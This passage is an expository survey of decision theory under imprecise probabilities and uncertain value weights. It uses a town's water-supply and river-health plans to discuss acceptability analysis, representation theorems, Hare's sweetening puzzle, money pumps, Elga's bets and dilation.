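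Such a scale would make comparisons true or false, but people would still need a way to find where a given theory lies on it. MacAskill and colleagues recommend spreading credence over several possible scalings. Suppose the town thinks the river model's unit is equally likely to be twice or half the supply model's. If it holds the supply unit fixed, the river unit averages 1.25 supply units and plan 4 wins. If it holds the river unit fixed instead, the supply unit averages 1.25 river units and plans 1 and 2 win. To choose between these calculations, the council would need a view about the absolute size of each unit, and it is hard to see where it would get one. In practice, then, people have to compare the units by making their own value judgement.

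### Reporting how often each option comes first

Analysts can also put probabilities on the value models without using those probabilities to select a winner. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) describes a method for finding which valuations would make each option the preferred one. The name stands for stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, though later authors usually write "multicriteria" instead of "multiobjective". The method is meant for groups, whose members don't have to state their preferences. A computer draws many sets of weights at random, ranks the options under each set and counts the results. It can also draw values for uncertain facts from probability distributions.

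An option's *acceptability index* is the share of cases in which it comes first. If all pairs (p, w) are equally likely, these indices are the areas measured earlier, about 41% for plan 4 and 29% each for plans 1 and 2. The method also reports the typical weights that support each option. The mean weight on supply is about 0.38 in the cases where plan 4 comes first, and about 0.58 for plans 1 and 2. A third figure, the share of forecasts for which an option is best at its typical weights, shows how far the result depends on uncertain facts. At a weight of 0.38, plan 4 is best for every forecast in the range, whereas at 0.58 plan 1 is best for only half of them. These figures can inform a councillor who doesn't accept any recommendation.

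*SMAA-2* extends the count to every rank. Plan 3, for example, never comes first and comes second in only about 3% of cases. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) also describes the *pairwise winning index*, the share of cases in which one option beats another. Plan 1 beats plan 5 in every case and plan 3 in about 92%. Plan 4 beats plan 3 in about 68% and plan 1 in about 51%.

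Some analysts turn these shares back into a partial order. In *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding in a new seven-valued logic* (2024), a dean comparing students draws 100,000 sets of weights and uses a threshold above one half to classify each preference as true, false or unknown. With a threshold of 90%, the town would count plan 1 as better than plan 3 but leave plans 1 and 4 unranked against each other. This method ranks more pairs than robust dominance does, but someone has to justify the choice of threshold.

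The results are easy to read, as IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* notes after tests on the benefits and risks of three medicines, but they are also easy to misinterpret. Plan 4's 41% is the probability that plan 4 is the right choice only if the council believes that all the pairs are equally likely. Even then, a share measures how often a plan wins, not by how much, so plans 1, 2 and 4 can have different shares although their expected scores are identical.

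A plan's share also depends on which other plans are available. Plans 1 and 2 split the cases in which supply has a high weight, much as two similar candidates split a vote. If the town withdrew plan 2, plan 1's share would rise from 29% to about 47%, even though plan 1 itself would be no better. Plan 4's share would rise from 41% to about 51%.

Arcidiacono and colleagues acknowledge that the usual assumption of equal probabilities is "not necessarily true" and try to learn the probabilities from what people say. Corrente and colleagues had earlier used statements such as "I have a certain tendency to prefer a to b" to look for probabilities under which the models that favour a are together more likely than those that favour b. Many different distributions usually satisfy the statements, so they average them. Arcidiacono and colleagues object that this method can give very different probabilities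 to almost identical models. They instead start from a reference model that fits the person's comparisons and make other models less probable the further they are from it.

This is better than assuming equal probabilities when people do have such tendencies. However, if the council reported a tendency to prefer plan 4 to plan 3, the analyst could infer only that w is more likely to be below 4/7 than above it. The mean weight could still be 0.45 or 0.55, so this wouldn't settle the choice between plan 4 and the first two plans. The analyst would again have a set of possibilities, now probability distributions over the weights, and could reduce it to one only by adding an assumption.

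### Are the limits of a range just as arbitrary?

A Bayesian can reply that sets of models are partly arbitrary too. The council's range fully counts a weight of 0.3 and ignores 0.299, although no councillor can tell them apart. A probability distribution could let plausibility decrease gradually. In the town's case, averaging also requires fewer invented numbers, because only the mean of w affects the result, whereas a range needs two endpoints.

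The reply is correct about the limits, but the list of E-admissible plans depends little on the limits for w in this case. With the hydrologists' range for p, the list is plans 1, 2 and 4 for any range of w that starts below 0.5 and ends above 0.44. The council could say 0.3 to 0.7, 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.1 to 0.9 and get the same list. Averaging, by contrast, recommends a different plan once the mean passes 0.5. This comparison favours the set partly because the town's problem has a tie at 0.5, in the middle of those ranges. If everyone had agreed that the mean was about 0.35, a small error in it would not have changed the recommendation. The limits can also matter a great deal, since maximality keeps plan 3 only because the hydrologists' range for p starts at 0.3, just below one third.

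Bayesians can test their conclusions by trying several distributions. But if the council tried every distribution over weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the means would cover that same range, so averaging wouldn't narrow it. MacAskill and colleagues assume exact credences only for simplicity. They say that someone with imprecise credences in moral theories should depart from maximising expected choiceworthiness in whatever way is right for imprecise probabilities generally. Their case for averaging therefore doesn't imply that the council should invent a precise distribution over its weights.

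The limits are easier to defend when they are based on people's judgements, such as their answers to Troffaes and Sahlin's questions about gambles. People may be unsure of their answers too, but they can check them against choices they would be willing to make. A range that an analyst has made up has no such support and is no better than a made-up distribution. In that case the analyst should show the council at which limits the list of allowed plans would change, so that its members can decide whether they accept the limits.

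## Should doubt about values be treated like doubt about probabilities?

The hydrologists' range for p and the council's range for w both run from 0.3 to 0.7. Better climate measurements could narrow the range for p, but it is much less clear what could narrow the range for w. There may be a correct weight that the council hasn't found, or no correct weight at all.

### Unknown and indeterminate values

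The weight is *unknown* if there is a correct exchange rate between water and river health but the council doesn't know it. It is *indeterminate* if the residents' values, or the facts about what is valuable, narrow the rate only to a range.

The main evidence for indeterminate value comes from small improvements. Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, takes an example from Ruth Chang. Four quarters are worth exactly as much as a dollar bill, so adding a penny to either side makes that side worth more. But a cup of tea may taste neither better nor worse than a cup of coffee. A little sugar improves the tea, but the sweetened tea still isn't better than the coffee, so the original tea and the coffee can't have been equally good. Chang says they are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

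Bales, Cohen and Handfield give a grimmer example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. You can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims, so saving your father comes with a small benefit. Few people would think this benefit settles whom to save. Bales and colleagues call such outcomes "incommensurate" and ignore any difference between being incommensurate and being on a par.

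The test shows that the options are not known to be equal, but it doesn't rule out ignorance. Someone who believed that one parent's survival was better, but didn't know which, would be just as unmoved by the counselling. Schulz (2023), in *Parity versus Ignorance*, defends the view that hard choices are hard because we don't know which option is better. *Hard Choices Made Harder* treats ambivalence as a matter of what a person wants, not what they believe about value.

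The distinction between an unknown weight and an indeterminate one matters for the Bayesian's proposal to average over value models. A councillor can be 60% confident that an unknown weight is above one half, but if the weight is indeterminate, there is no fact to be confident about, so choosing a mean for w amounts to making a new value judgement. The distinction also matters for deciding whether to delay. Residents can only discover a weight through study if it already exists, although debate might lead them to form a firmer view.

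### What the representation theorems assume

A *representation theorem* shows that if a person's preferences between options meet certain conditions, the person ranks the options as if by calculating expected values. Savage proved one such theorem, but much of the work on incomplete preferences builds on another, by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which an option can lead, in each state, to a lottery with known chances. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, give the example of an option that pays $10 or $20 with equal chances if the Republicans win the next election. If they lose, it pays $5 with probability 0.25 and $10 with probability 0.75.

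Anscombe and Aumann's theorem has four main conditions:

- **Ordering.** The person's preferences are transitive and complete.
- **Independence.** The person prefers X to Y exactly when they prefer a lottery between X and some third option Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity.** No option is infinitely better than another. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then a lottery with a small enough chance of X, and Z otherwise, is worse than Y.
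- **State-independence.** The person ranks two prizes the same way whether they would receive them in every state or in only one, provided that the state isn't negligible.

The person's preferences then fit exactly one probability distribution and, apart from the choice of scale, exactly one value model that is the same in every state.

Seidenfeld and colleagues drop completeness and keep transitivity and independence, but they have to weaken continuity. For example, suppose a person ranks three prizes. The worst has value 0, the best has value 1, and the middle one could have any value strictly between them. The middle prize beats the worst under every value model, so continuity would require it also to beat some lottery with a small chance of the best prize and the worst prize otherwise. But however small that chance is, the middle prize has a lower value than the lottery under some value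 models. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore require only that strict preferences carry over in a suitable way when options approach a limit.

From these three weaker conditions, they derive a convex set of functions that represents the person's preferences. Each function assigns a value to every option, and the value of a lottery between options is the average of their values. If the town values options by adding up weighted scores, each function consists of four weights, one for each combination of state and objective. For an admissible pair (p, w), these weights are

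| | Supply | River health |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | pw | p(1 − w) |
| State 2 | (1 − p)w | (1 − p)(1 − w) |

A function could also use other weights, such as 0.5 on supply in state 1 and 0.5 on river health in state 2. No single pair produces these weights, because the value model would have to change with the state, so that only supply matters in state 1 and only river health matters in state 2.

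Once a town's value model can change from state to state, its probabilities can no longer be inferred from its choices. The weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit a town that considers the two states equally likely, but also one that gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 and counts everything that happens in state 2 four times as heavily. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the state-independence condition allows such alternative readings even when preferences are complete. It guarantees only that exactly one reading uses the same value model in every state, and theorists choose that one by convention.

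Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecision in beliefs from indecision in tastes. A person undecided only in beliefs has one value model and several probability distributions, while a person undecided only in tastes has one distribution and several value models. They show that, given independence and continuity, preferences fit at least one of these two models exactly when they satisfy a limited form of completeness. The town fits neither model because it is undecided about both probabilities and values.

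*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) allows indecision about both probabilities and values. It gives two sets of conditions under which a person's preferences correspond to agreement among a set of probability distributions and value models, but only for finitely many prizes. *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom* (Borie, 2023) obtains this kind of result in Savage's setting, with fewer restrictions on the outcomes. That setting is closer to the town's problem because its options lead directly to outcomes, without built-in lotteries. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) proposes separate measures of how incomplete a person's beliefs and tastes are.

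These theorems show that a person can leave many options unranked and still meet demanding conditions of consistency. This answers one objection to using sets of value models, that incomplete preferences must be disorderly. But the theorems can't show whether a weight is unknown or indeterminate, because both kinds of doubt can lead to the same preferences. Seidenfeld and colleagues don't claim that the pairs in their representation are the person's real beliefs and values.

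Their work shows one difference between the two kinds of doubt. When a person learns that some states are impossible, each pair's probabilities are updated by conditioning, but its value model for the remaining states stays the same. News about rainfall can therefore shrink the range for p without changing the range for w.

### Two councillors with no compromise between them

Suppose the council has two members. Ana thinks p and w are both 0.7, while Ben thinks both are 0.3. Setting both to 0.5 looks like a natural compromise.

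Another plan gives perfect supply and a dead river in state 1, and no supply and a perfect river in state 2. Ana values it at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and Ben gets the same total from 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7. Both prefer it to a plan that scores 0.55 on both objectives in both states. But under the compromise, the first plan scores only 0.5, which reverses a preference that Ana and Ben share.

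No other compromise works either. Seidenfeld and colleagues state a theorem about two people who differ in both their probabilities and their values, but agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes. The only probability-value pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are the two people's own. For the town's weighted sums, the reason is easy to see:

1. Ana's four weights are 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. Ben's are 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49.
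2. A ranking based on weighted scores respects all their shared preferences only if its weights are an average of theirs, possibly an unequal one. The two middle weights therefore stay at 0.21, and the two outer weights add up to 0.58.
3. In any admissible pair, the product of the outer weights equals the product of the middle weights, since both are p(1 − p)w(1 − w). The outer weights must therefore multiply to 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0441.
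4. The only two numbers that add up to 0.58 and multiply to 0.0441 are 0.49 and 0.09. Those are Ana's weights in one order and Ben's in the other.

This problem would not arise if Ana and Ben disagreed only about p or only about w. The average of their weights would then always come from an admissible pair, with the disputed number between the two they hold.

So a set of pairs can represent orderly preferences without being convex or even connected. Levi, who wanted such sets to be convex, proposed restricting the principle that a compromise must respect shared preferences. Seidenfeld and colleagues were unwilling to restrict it. Levi has a good case in this example. Ana likes the plan because she expects state 1 and cares mostly about water, whereas Ben expects state 2 and cares mostly about the river. Each thinks the other reached the right conclusion from a wrong forecast and the wrong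 priorities. If the council adopted Ana's forecast and Ben's weight, it would value the plan at only 0.42.

How the town combines its ranges therefore affects whether it can rank the two plans. It has so far allowed every p from 0.3 to 0.7 with every w from 0.3 to 0.7, which leaves the plans unranked. If it allowed only Ana's pair and Ben's pair, the first plan would dominate the second. The representation theorems allow sets of either shape. Combining every forecast with every weight is sensible when separate groups supply the two ranges, as the hydrologists and the council do, because the forecast then gives no reason to exclude any of the weights.

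The theorem also creates a technical difficulty for state-independence. Seidenfeld and colleagues take two people who rank three prizes in the same order. The first gives the middle prize a value of 0.1 and state 1 a probability of 0.1, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.3. Only these two pairs of value and probability fit the preferences the two people share. They then add that the middle prize is strictly better than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best prize and strictly worse than one with a 40% chance, where both gambles otherwise give the worst prize. The first person considers the middle prize exactly as good as the 10% gamble, and the second considers it exactly as good as the 40% gamble, so neither pair fits the enlarged set of preferences. No other pair fits it either, although these preferences still satisfy a version of all the conditions except completeness.

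Seidenfeld and colleagues add a fifth condition for negligible states and obtain an approximate result. For any finite list of prizes and any small margin ε, some pair of a probability and a utility fits the preferences, with each prize's value varying by at most ε across a set of states whose total probability is at least 1 − ε. This is close enough for practical purposes, because the counterexample depends on strict preferences exactly at the limits of the range.

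### Why lotteries don't make the rules agree

The failure of convexity affects the choice between maximality and E-admissibility. The two rules agree when the value model is known, the credal set is closed and convex, and lotteries are available, because any option that is never best then loses to some lottery, as plan 3 lost to the coin toss. Schervish and colleagues prove this. They deliberately consider only known value models, because the convexity of the credal set is then uncontroversial.

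To see what happens when both p and w are in doubt, let each range from 0 to 1 and consider four new options.

| Option | Supply, state 1 | River health, state 1 | Supply, state 2 | River health, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| h | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Option h is never best. We can check this by writing A for pw and D for (1 − p)(1 − w), the weights on the two scores where h does well.

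1. Option f leads h by 0.1 − 0.7D, so h can match f only if D is at least 1/7.
2. Option g leads h by 0.1 − 0.7A, so h can match g only if A is at least 1/7.
3. Option c leads h by 0.35 − 0.6(A + D), so h can match c only if A + D is at least 7/12, or about 0.583.
4. The square root of A is at most (p + w)/2, and the square root of D is at most 1 − (p + w)/2. The two roots therefore add up to at most 1.
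5. If A and D are both at least 1/7, each root is at least 0.378, so neither can be more than 0.622. The largest possible value of A + D is then about 0.143 + 0.387 = 0.53, which is less than 0.583.

So whenever h matches both f and g, c beats it. E-admissibility rejects h.

However, no lottery over f, g and c beats h under every pair. When p and w are both 1, only supply in state 1 counts, and f, g and c are worth 0.7, 0 and 0.35. When p and w are both 0, only river health in state 2 counts, and they are worth 0, 0.7 and 0.35. Each option, and so any lottery over them, averages 0.35 across these two pairs. Any lottery is therefore worth at most 0.35 under at least one of the pairs, while h is worth 0.6 under both. Maximality therefore keeps h even if the town can use any lottery.

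The average of those two pairs' weights explains this result. It puts 0.5 on supply in state 1 and 0.5 on river health in state 2, which makes h worth 0.6 and the other three options worth 0.35 each. If only p were in doubt, averaging the weights from two pairs would always give the weights of another pair in the set, and h would be best under that pair. Here no admissible pair gives these average weights, because w would have to be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

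The rules can disagree even when the ranges are narrower than 0 to 1, although the town's own ranges, 0.3 to 0.7, are slightly too narrow. Within them, h is worth at most 0.348, so c is always better. If both ranges run from 0.25 to 0.75, h is worth 0.375 when p and w are both 0.25 or both 0.75. No lottery over the other options averages more than 0.35 across those two pairs, so the rules disagree.

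Comparing two options at a time can't settle whether the averaged weights belong in the set. If one option ranks above another under every admissible pair, it also does so under every average of their weights, so adding the averages would leave robust dominance unchanged. A choice among all four options can settle it, because h is E-admissible only if the averaged weights are allowed. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane build a theory of choice on E-admissibility, working mainly with doubt about probabilities.

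Someone who rejects plan 3 because a coin toss would be better has no such reason to reject h. Levi's more general argument still applies, since h isn't best under any pair the town considers admissible. But that argument is only as strong as the assumption that the same weight applies in both states. Suppose state 1 is a drought and state 2 is a wet period. Residents could reasonably care mainly about supply in a drought and about the river when there is plenty of water, and h would suit them well.

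If the council thinks this might be right, it should give a separate range for w in each state. The resulting set of weights is convex, because each limit on p or on either w becomes a linear limit on the four weights. The two rules then agree again if lotteries are available. If every range runs from 0 to 1, both rules allow h.

### Hare's two boxes

In *Take the sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) presents a puzzle that challenges robust dominance and every rule that respects it. Hare imagines a person who can't rank two prizes, say a ski holiday and a week by the sea. Adding a dollar to either prize wouldn't help the person decide. A fair coin determines which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, and someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes.

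| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | Ski holiday | Week by the sea |
| Bonus box | Week by the sea + $1 | Ski holiday + $1 |

Every value model favours the bonus box. If a model gives the ski holiday a value of x and the week by the sea a value of y, the plain box is worth (x + y)/2, and the bonus box is worth that plus the value of a dollar. But the person knows before choosing that, whichever way the coin landed, they won't prefer what is in the bonus box to what is in the plain box. If it landed heads, the bonus box holds the week by the sea and a dollar, which they don't prefer to the ski holiday. If it landed tails, it holds the ski holiday and a dollar, which they don't prefer to the week by the sea.

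The puzzle arises only if neither prize is better, not if the values are merely unknown. Suppose the ski holiday is in fact better by d, and the dollar is worth r, which is less than d. The bonus box is worse by d − r on heads and better by d + r on tails, so on average it is better by r. The same calculation works if the week by the sea is better. In either case, the person can't say that neither box contains the better prize, only that they don't know which box does.

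Schoenfield thinks that the person may then take either box. In her version, you can pay for 50 extra meals a day for homeless people or for an arts programme at a poor school, and the two are on a par. The office for one is to the east and the office for the other is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and you could give him a lift. Every combination of probabilities and values favours going east, yet you are certain that going east won't lead to a better outcome than going west.

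She argues that we care about expected value only because it helps us get outcomes that are actually valuable. So if we are certain that neither option will lead to a better outcome than the other, our concern for value doesn't support requiring either one. She compares a theory that still requires one of them to a doctor who insists on spinach over kale when neither would make the patient healthier than the other. She concludes that every existing decision theory for such cases is mistaken, because they all require us to choose an option whenever it is better under every admissible pair.

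Bales and colleagues reach the same verdict through a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an option if, in every state, its consequence is no worse than that of any alternative. They apply it only where the choice doesn't affect which state occurs, because otherwise it could permit someone to ignore an air-raid siren on the grounds that they will either die or survive. They use the principle against Hare's preferred theory, *prospectism*, a close relative of E-admissibility that considers every coherent way of completing a person's preferences.

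In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend taking the bonus. One argument for the other side is that you may defer to your future self, who will know how the coin landed and won't prefer the contents of the bonus box. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference can't be a general rule. Suppose one lottery gives you sugar in your tea on heads and another gives it to you on tails. You know your future self won't be indifferent between the two results, but you should be indifferent between the lotteries now.

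They also argue that the bonus box does offer something the person cares about. Suppose the prizes are a career as a lawyer and a career as a poet, and the bonus is an extra dollar of salary. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. Both boxes give the same chance of the more fulfilling career, but the bonus box offers more money on average. The person therefore has a reason to prefer the bonus box, even though they won't prefer its contents overall once they open it.

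This reason looks trivial when only a dollar is at stake, but another of their examples involves a larger loss. You can have a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days' holiday, or toss a coin for either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You might be unable to rank the first package against either of the other two. But the coin toss averages only $150,000 and 30 days. If you value both money and holidays in proportion to their amount, taking the coin toss means giving up $10,000 and five days on average, whatever exchange rate you use between them. Schoenfield's principle would permit this too, which seems hard to accept when the loss is this large.

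Francis and Gustafsson's direct argument starts by swapping the prizes in the plain box, so that it gives the week by the sea on heads and the ski holiday on tails. The bonus box is better than this swapped box however the coin lands. If the swapped box is exactly as good as the plain box, then by transitivity the bonus box is better than the plain box too.

Someone who can't rank the holidays may not accept that the swap makes no difference. Francis and Gustafsson therefore derive this claim from swaps that seem uncontroversial, using a third outcome, such as a week of illness, that is worse than both holidays in every respect. The table shows four lotteries over three equally likely states.

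| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ski | Sea | Illness |
| 2 | Illness | Sea | Ski |
| 3 | Sea | Illness | Ski |
| 4 | Sea | Ski | Illness |

Each lottery differs from the one before only in which of two equally likely states brings a holiday and which brings the illness. Since everyone can rank a holiday against illness, it shouldn't matter which state brings which. So lotteries 1 and 4 must be equally good. Both bring illness in state 3, so that state can be ignored, leaving only the swap between the two holidays.

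Someone who would permit the plain box must reject a step in this argument, most likely transitivity. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory for incomplete preferences must violate transitivity if it says that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another. A stronger version of Competitiveness, which Bales and colleagues find plausible but don't rely on, requires people to choose an option that is sometimes better than its rival and never worse. This version even leads to a cycle. Let A and B be unranked prizes, and let A+ be A with a small bonus that leaves it unranked against B. The states are again equally likely.

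| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ | B | A |
| 2 | A | A+ | B |
| 3 | B | A | A+ |

Lottery 1 beats lottery 2 in state 1, and the two are unranked in the other states. Lottery 2 likewise beats lottery 3 in one state and is unranked against it in the others, and the same is true of lottery 3 against lottery 1. But all three offer equal chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good under robust dominance.

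*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also recommends comparing lotteries by their chances of each outcome, even when some outcomes are unranked. This seems the better view for Hare's boxes, because the coin doesn't affect how good either holiday is. Permitting the plain box amounts to letting the value model change with the coin. The plain box comes out ahead if skiing counts for more on heads and the sea counts for more on tails.

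For rainfall, the equivalent assumption can be reasonable, since a drought may change how much water matters compared with the river. Before rejecting a plan because every value model counts against it, the town should ask whether its residents would use the same weights in both states. If they wouldn't, a plan that provides water in a drought and a healthy river in wet years may deserve to stay on the list.

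## Do unranked options lead to bad sequences of choices?

So far the town has made a single choice from a fixed list. People and councils often choose repeatedly, and a rule that seems reasonable for each choice may still allow a bad result overall.

Suppose the town owns a plan that scores 0.52 on supply and 0.5 on river health in both states, so that only the weight w matters. A contractor offers to swap it for a plan that scores 0.2 and 0.9. The town's plan is worth 0.5 + 0.02w and the new one 0.9 − 0.7w, so the new one is better if w is below about 0.556 and worse above that. The council's range, 0.3 to 0.7, includes values on both sides, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit the swap. The contractor then offers a plan that scores 0.5 on both objectives. This is better than the town's current plan if w is above about 0.571, so both rules permit this swap too. The town ends up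 with a lower supply score than it started with and the same river health, which is worse under every weight in the council's range.

The first swap makes sense only if the weight is at most 0.556, and the second only if it is at least 0.571, so a council that had settled on one weight would have refused at least one of them. Philosophers call a series of trades that leaves someone worse off in this way a *money pump*.

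The loss can be large. If the town starts with a plan that scores 1 for supply and 0.5 for the river, it can swap to one that scores 0.2 and 0.9, then to 0.38 and 0.5, then to 0 and 0.67, and finally to 0.08 and 0.5. Each swap is permitted because the new plan is unranked against the one before it, but together the four swaps take the town from full supply to almost none, with no gain for the river.

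### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses a similar sequence to argue against imprecise probabilities. Someone receives two offers, one right after the other, to bet on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

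The person cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H between the two. Refusing both bets is $5 worse than taking both, whether or not H is true. Elga therefore holds that a perfectly rational person would take at least one.

Suppose the person's probability for H, p, ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected gain of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Each bet is therefore unranked against refusing it, so maximality and E-admissibility allow the person to refuse both in turn. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

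Elga considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. The person would pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. But if the evidence doesn't support an exact probability, it is odd that it would support an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows the person's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so they then take bet B. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, someone who chose to wear a rain poncho would have to become confident that it will rain. This seems right, since a person's choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

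Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise that refusing both bets is irrational. Levi rejected that premise. According to Elga, Levi thought that a rational person need not use the same probability distribution in two different decisions, and that requiring this would make people's judgements too rigid over time.

### Ways to avoid the loss

Those who find the loss unacceptable can apply the rules to whole plans instead of single choices. If the town expects the contractor's first two offers, it has three possible results to compare. Swapping twice is worse than keeping the original plan under every weight, so both rules exclude it. They also exclude refusing both of Elga's bets, because taking both is $5 better under every distribution.

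Planning ahead requires the town to know which offers are coming, and it doesn't settle what the town will do later. Once the town has swapped its first plan for the one that scores 0.2 and 0.9, it can only choose whether to swap again, and either choice is permissible when considered alone. A cautious town could refuse the first swap to avoid this position, but it would then give up a plan with a much healthier river just because it expects a bad offer that it could refuse.

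The town could instead adopt a plan, such as swapping once and then stopping, and keep to it. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She is offered bet B in two situations, one where she has already refused bet A and one where B is the only bet she is offered. Taking or refusing B has the same consequences in both, so Elga sees no reason why she must take it in one but not the other. If breaking a plan doesn't bother her, he thinks a ban on breaking plans is no more plausible than a ban on breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to a proposal, adapted from Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, that a sequence of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is rational.

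*Resolute choice* is the view that people should sometimes keep to a plan even when it no longer serves their desires at the time. Its defenders reply that people who do so satisfy their desires better overall. The view is most controversial when the plan requires someone to choose an option they now like less. Sally's plan doesn't require this, because she ranks neither taking nor refusing bet B above the other. It only settles a choice that her beliefs and desires leave open, which is a small demand if it saves her $5.

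A third approach is to refuse any option that is worse than one already turned down. The town turned down scores of 0.52 and 0.5 when it made the first swap, so it must now refuse 0.5 and 0.5. It needs a record of past offers but no forecast of future ones. As long as its range for w stays the same, this policy always leaves it something to choose:

1. Suppose the plan it holds isn't worse than anything it has turned down.
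2. If a new offer is better than the plan it holds, the offer can't be worse than anything turned down either. Otherwise, by transitivity, the plan it holds would be worse than that too.
3. The town can therefore accept every offer that is better than what it has. It can refuse all other offers.

This argument fails if the council changes its mind about the weights. Suppose that after the first swap it narrows its range for w to between 0.6 and 0.7. The plan it holds is now worth at most 0.48, so a plan worth 0.5 would be better under every weight in that range. The policy still forbids switching to it, because the council once turned down something slightly better. Options the council turned down before changing its mind should therefore no longer count.

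The policy also needs adjusting for Elga's bets. Someone who refuses both ends up with $0, which is worse than bet A alone under only some distributions. It is worse than taking both bets, but the person turned down that combination only in the sense that refusing bet A made it impossible. To apply the policy here, they again need foresight, because they have to know what later offers would have made possible.

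In another reply, *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) gives a rule that avoids refusing both bets, but then constructs a more complicated puzzle that is harder to escape. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

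### Is permission as bad as a requirement?

Maximality and E-admissibility permit these losses but don't require them, since a person following either rule can take both bets. Gamma-maximin can require the losses if the person considers one bet at a time. The lowest expected gain is −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B, so the rule requires refusing each.

Still, permitting these swaps can do harm. If the town tossed a coin over each permitted swap, it would end up with the worse plan after the contractor's first two offers a quarter of the time. Maximising expected utility doesn't permit such a loss, because someone who accepts two swaps between equally good options ends up with something as good as what they started with.

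If a rule requires choices that together lead to a loss, that is a reason to reject the rule, or at least that way of applying it. A rule that merely permits such choices gives incomplete advice about sequences, which a policy such as keeping to a plan can supplement. Maximality and E-admissibility are already incomplete for single choices, because they can permit several options without choosing between them. The trading objection is therefore a good reason to add a policy for sequences, but not to invent an exact weight or probability.

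### When information widens the range

A person who applies Gamma-maximin to Elga's bets can avoid the loss by looking ahead. They can see that if they take bet A, they will also take bet B and gain $5 for certain, while if they refuse bet A, they will end up with $0. In other cases, looking ahead causes a different problem.

Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin. Another event, independent of the coin, has a probability q somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads, so its expected gain is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, whatever q is.

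Before deciding whether to bet, the person can learn for free whether "heads" and the event agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. The probability of agreement is

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5.

The probability that heads and the event are both true is 0.5q. If the answer is "agree", the probability of heads is therefore 0.5q/0.5 = q. If the answer is "disagree", it is 1 − q. Either way, the probability of heads was exactly 0.5 before the answer and can now be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Theorists call it *dilation* when the range for a probability widens whichever answer the person receives.

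The bet's lowest expected gain is now 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 after either answer, so a Gamma-maximin chooser would refuse the bet and get 0. A chooser who foresees this compares an expected gain of 0.1 without the answer to 0 with it, and would pay any amount below 0.1 to avoid hearing the answer.

With an exact probability, free information never has negative value, because a person can ignore an answer they don't expect to be useful. If q is 0.7, for example, the person should bet after "agree", with an expected gain of 0.3, and refuse after "disagree". Their overall expected gain is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, compared with 0.1 without the information. For every q in the range, someone who knew q would expect to gain at least 0.1 after hearing the answer. The Gamma-maximin chooser therefore pays to avoid information that isn't harmful under any distribution in the credal set.

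The table shows the plans available to someone who hears the answer.

| Plan | Expected gain | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bet only after "agree" | 0.5(q − 0.4) | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| Bet only after "disagree" | 0.5(0.6 − q) | −0.15 | 0.25 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin would choose "always bet" from this list, so the trouble comes from applying the rule again after the answer. A person who re-evaluates the bet at that point judges it by the worst case, which is a q of 0.1 after "agree" and 0.9 after "disagree", even though q can't have both values.

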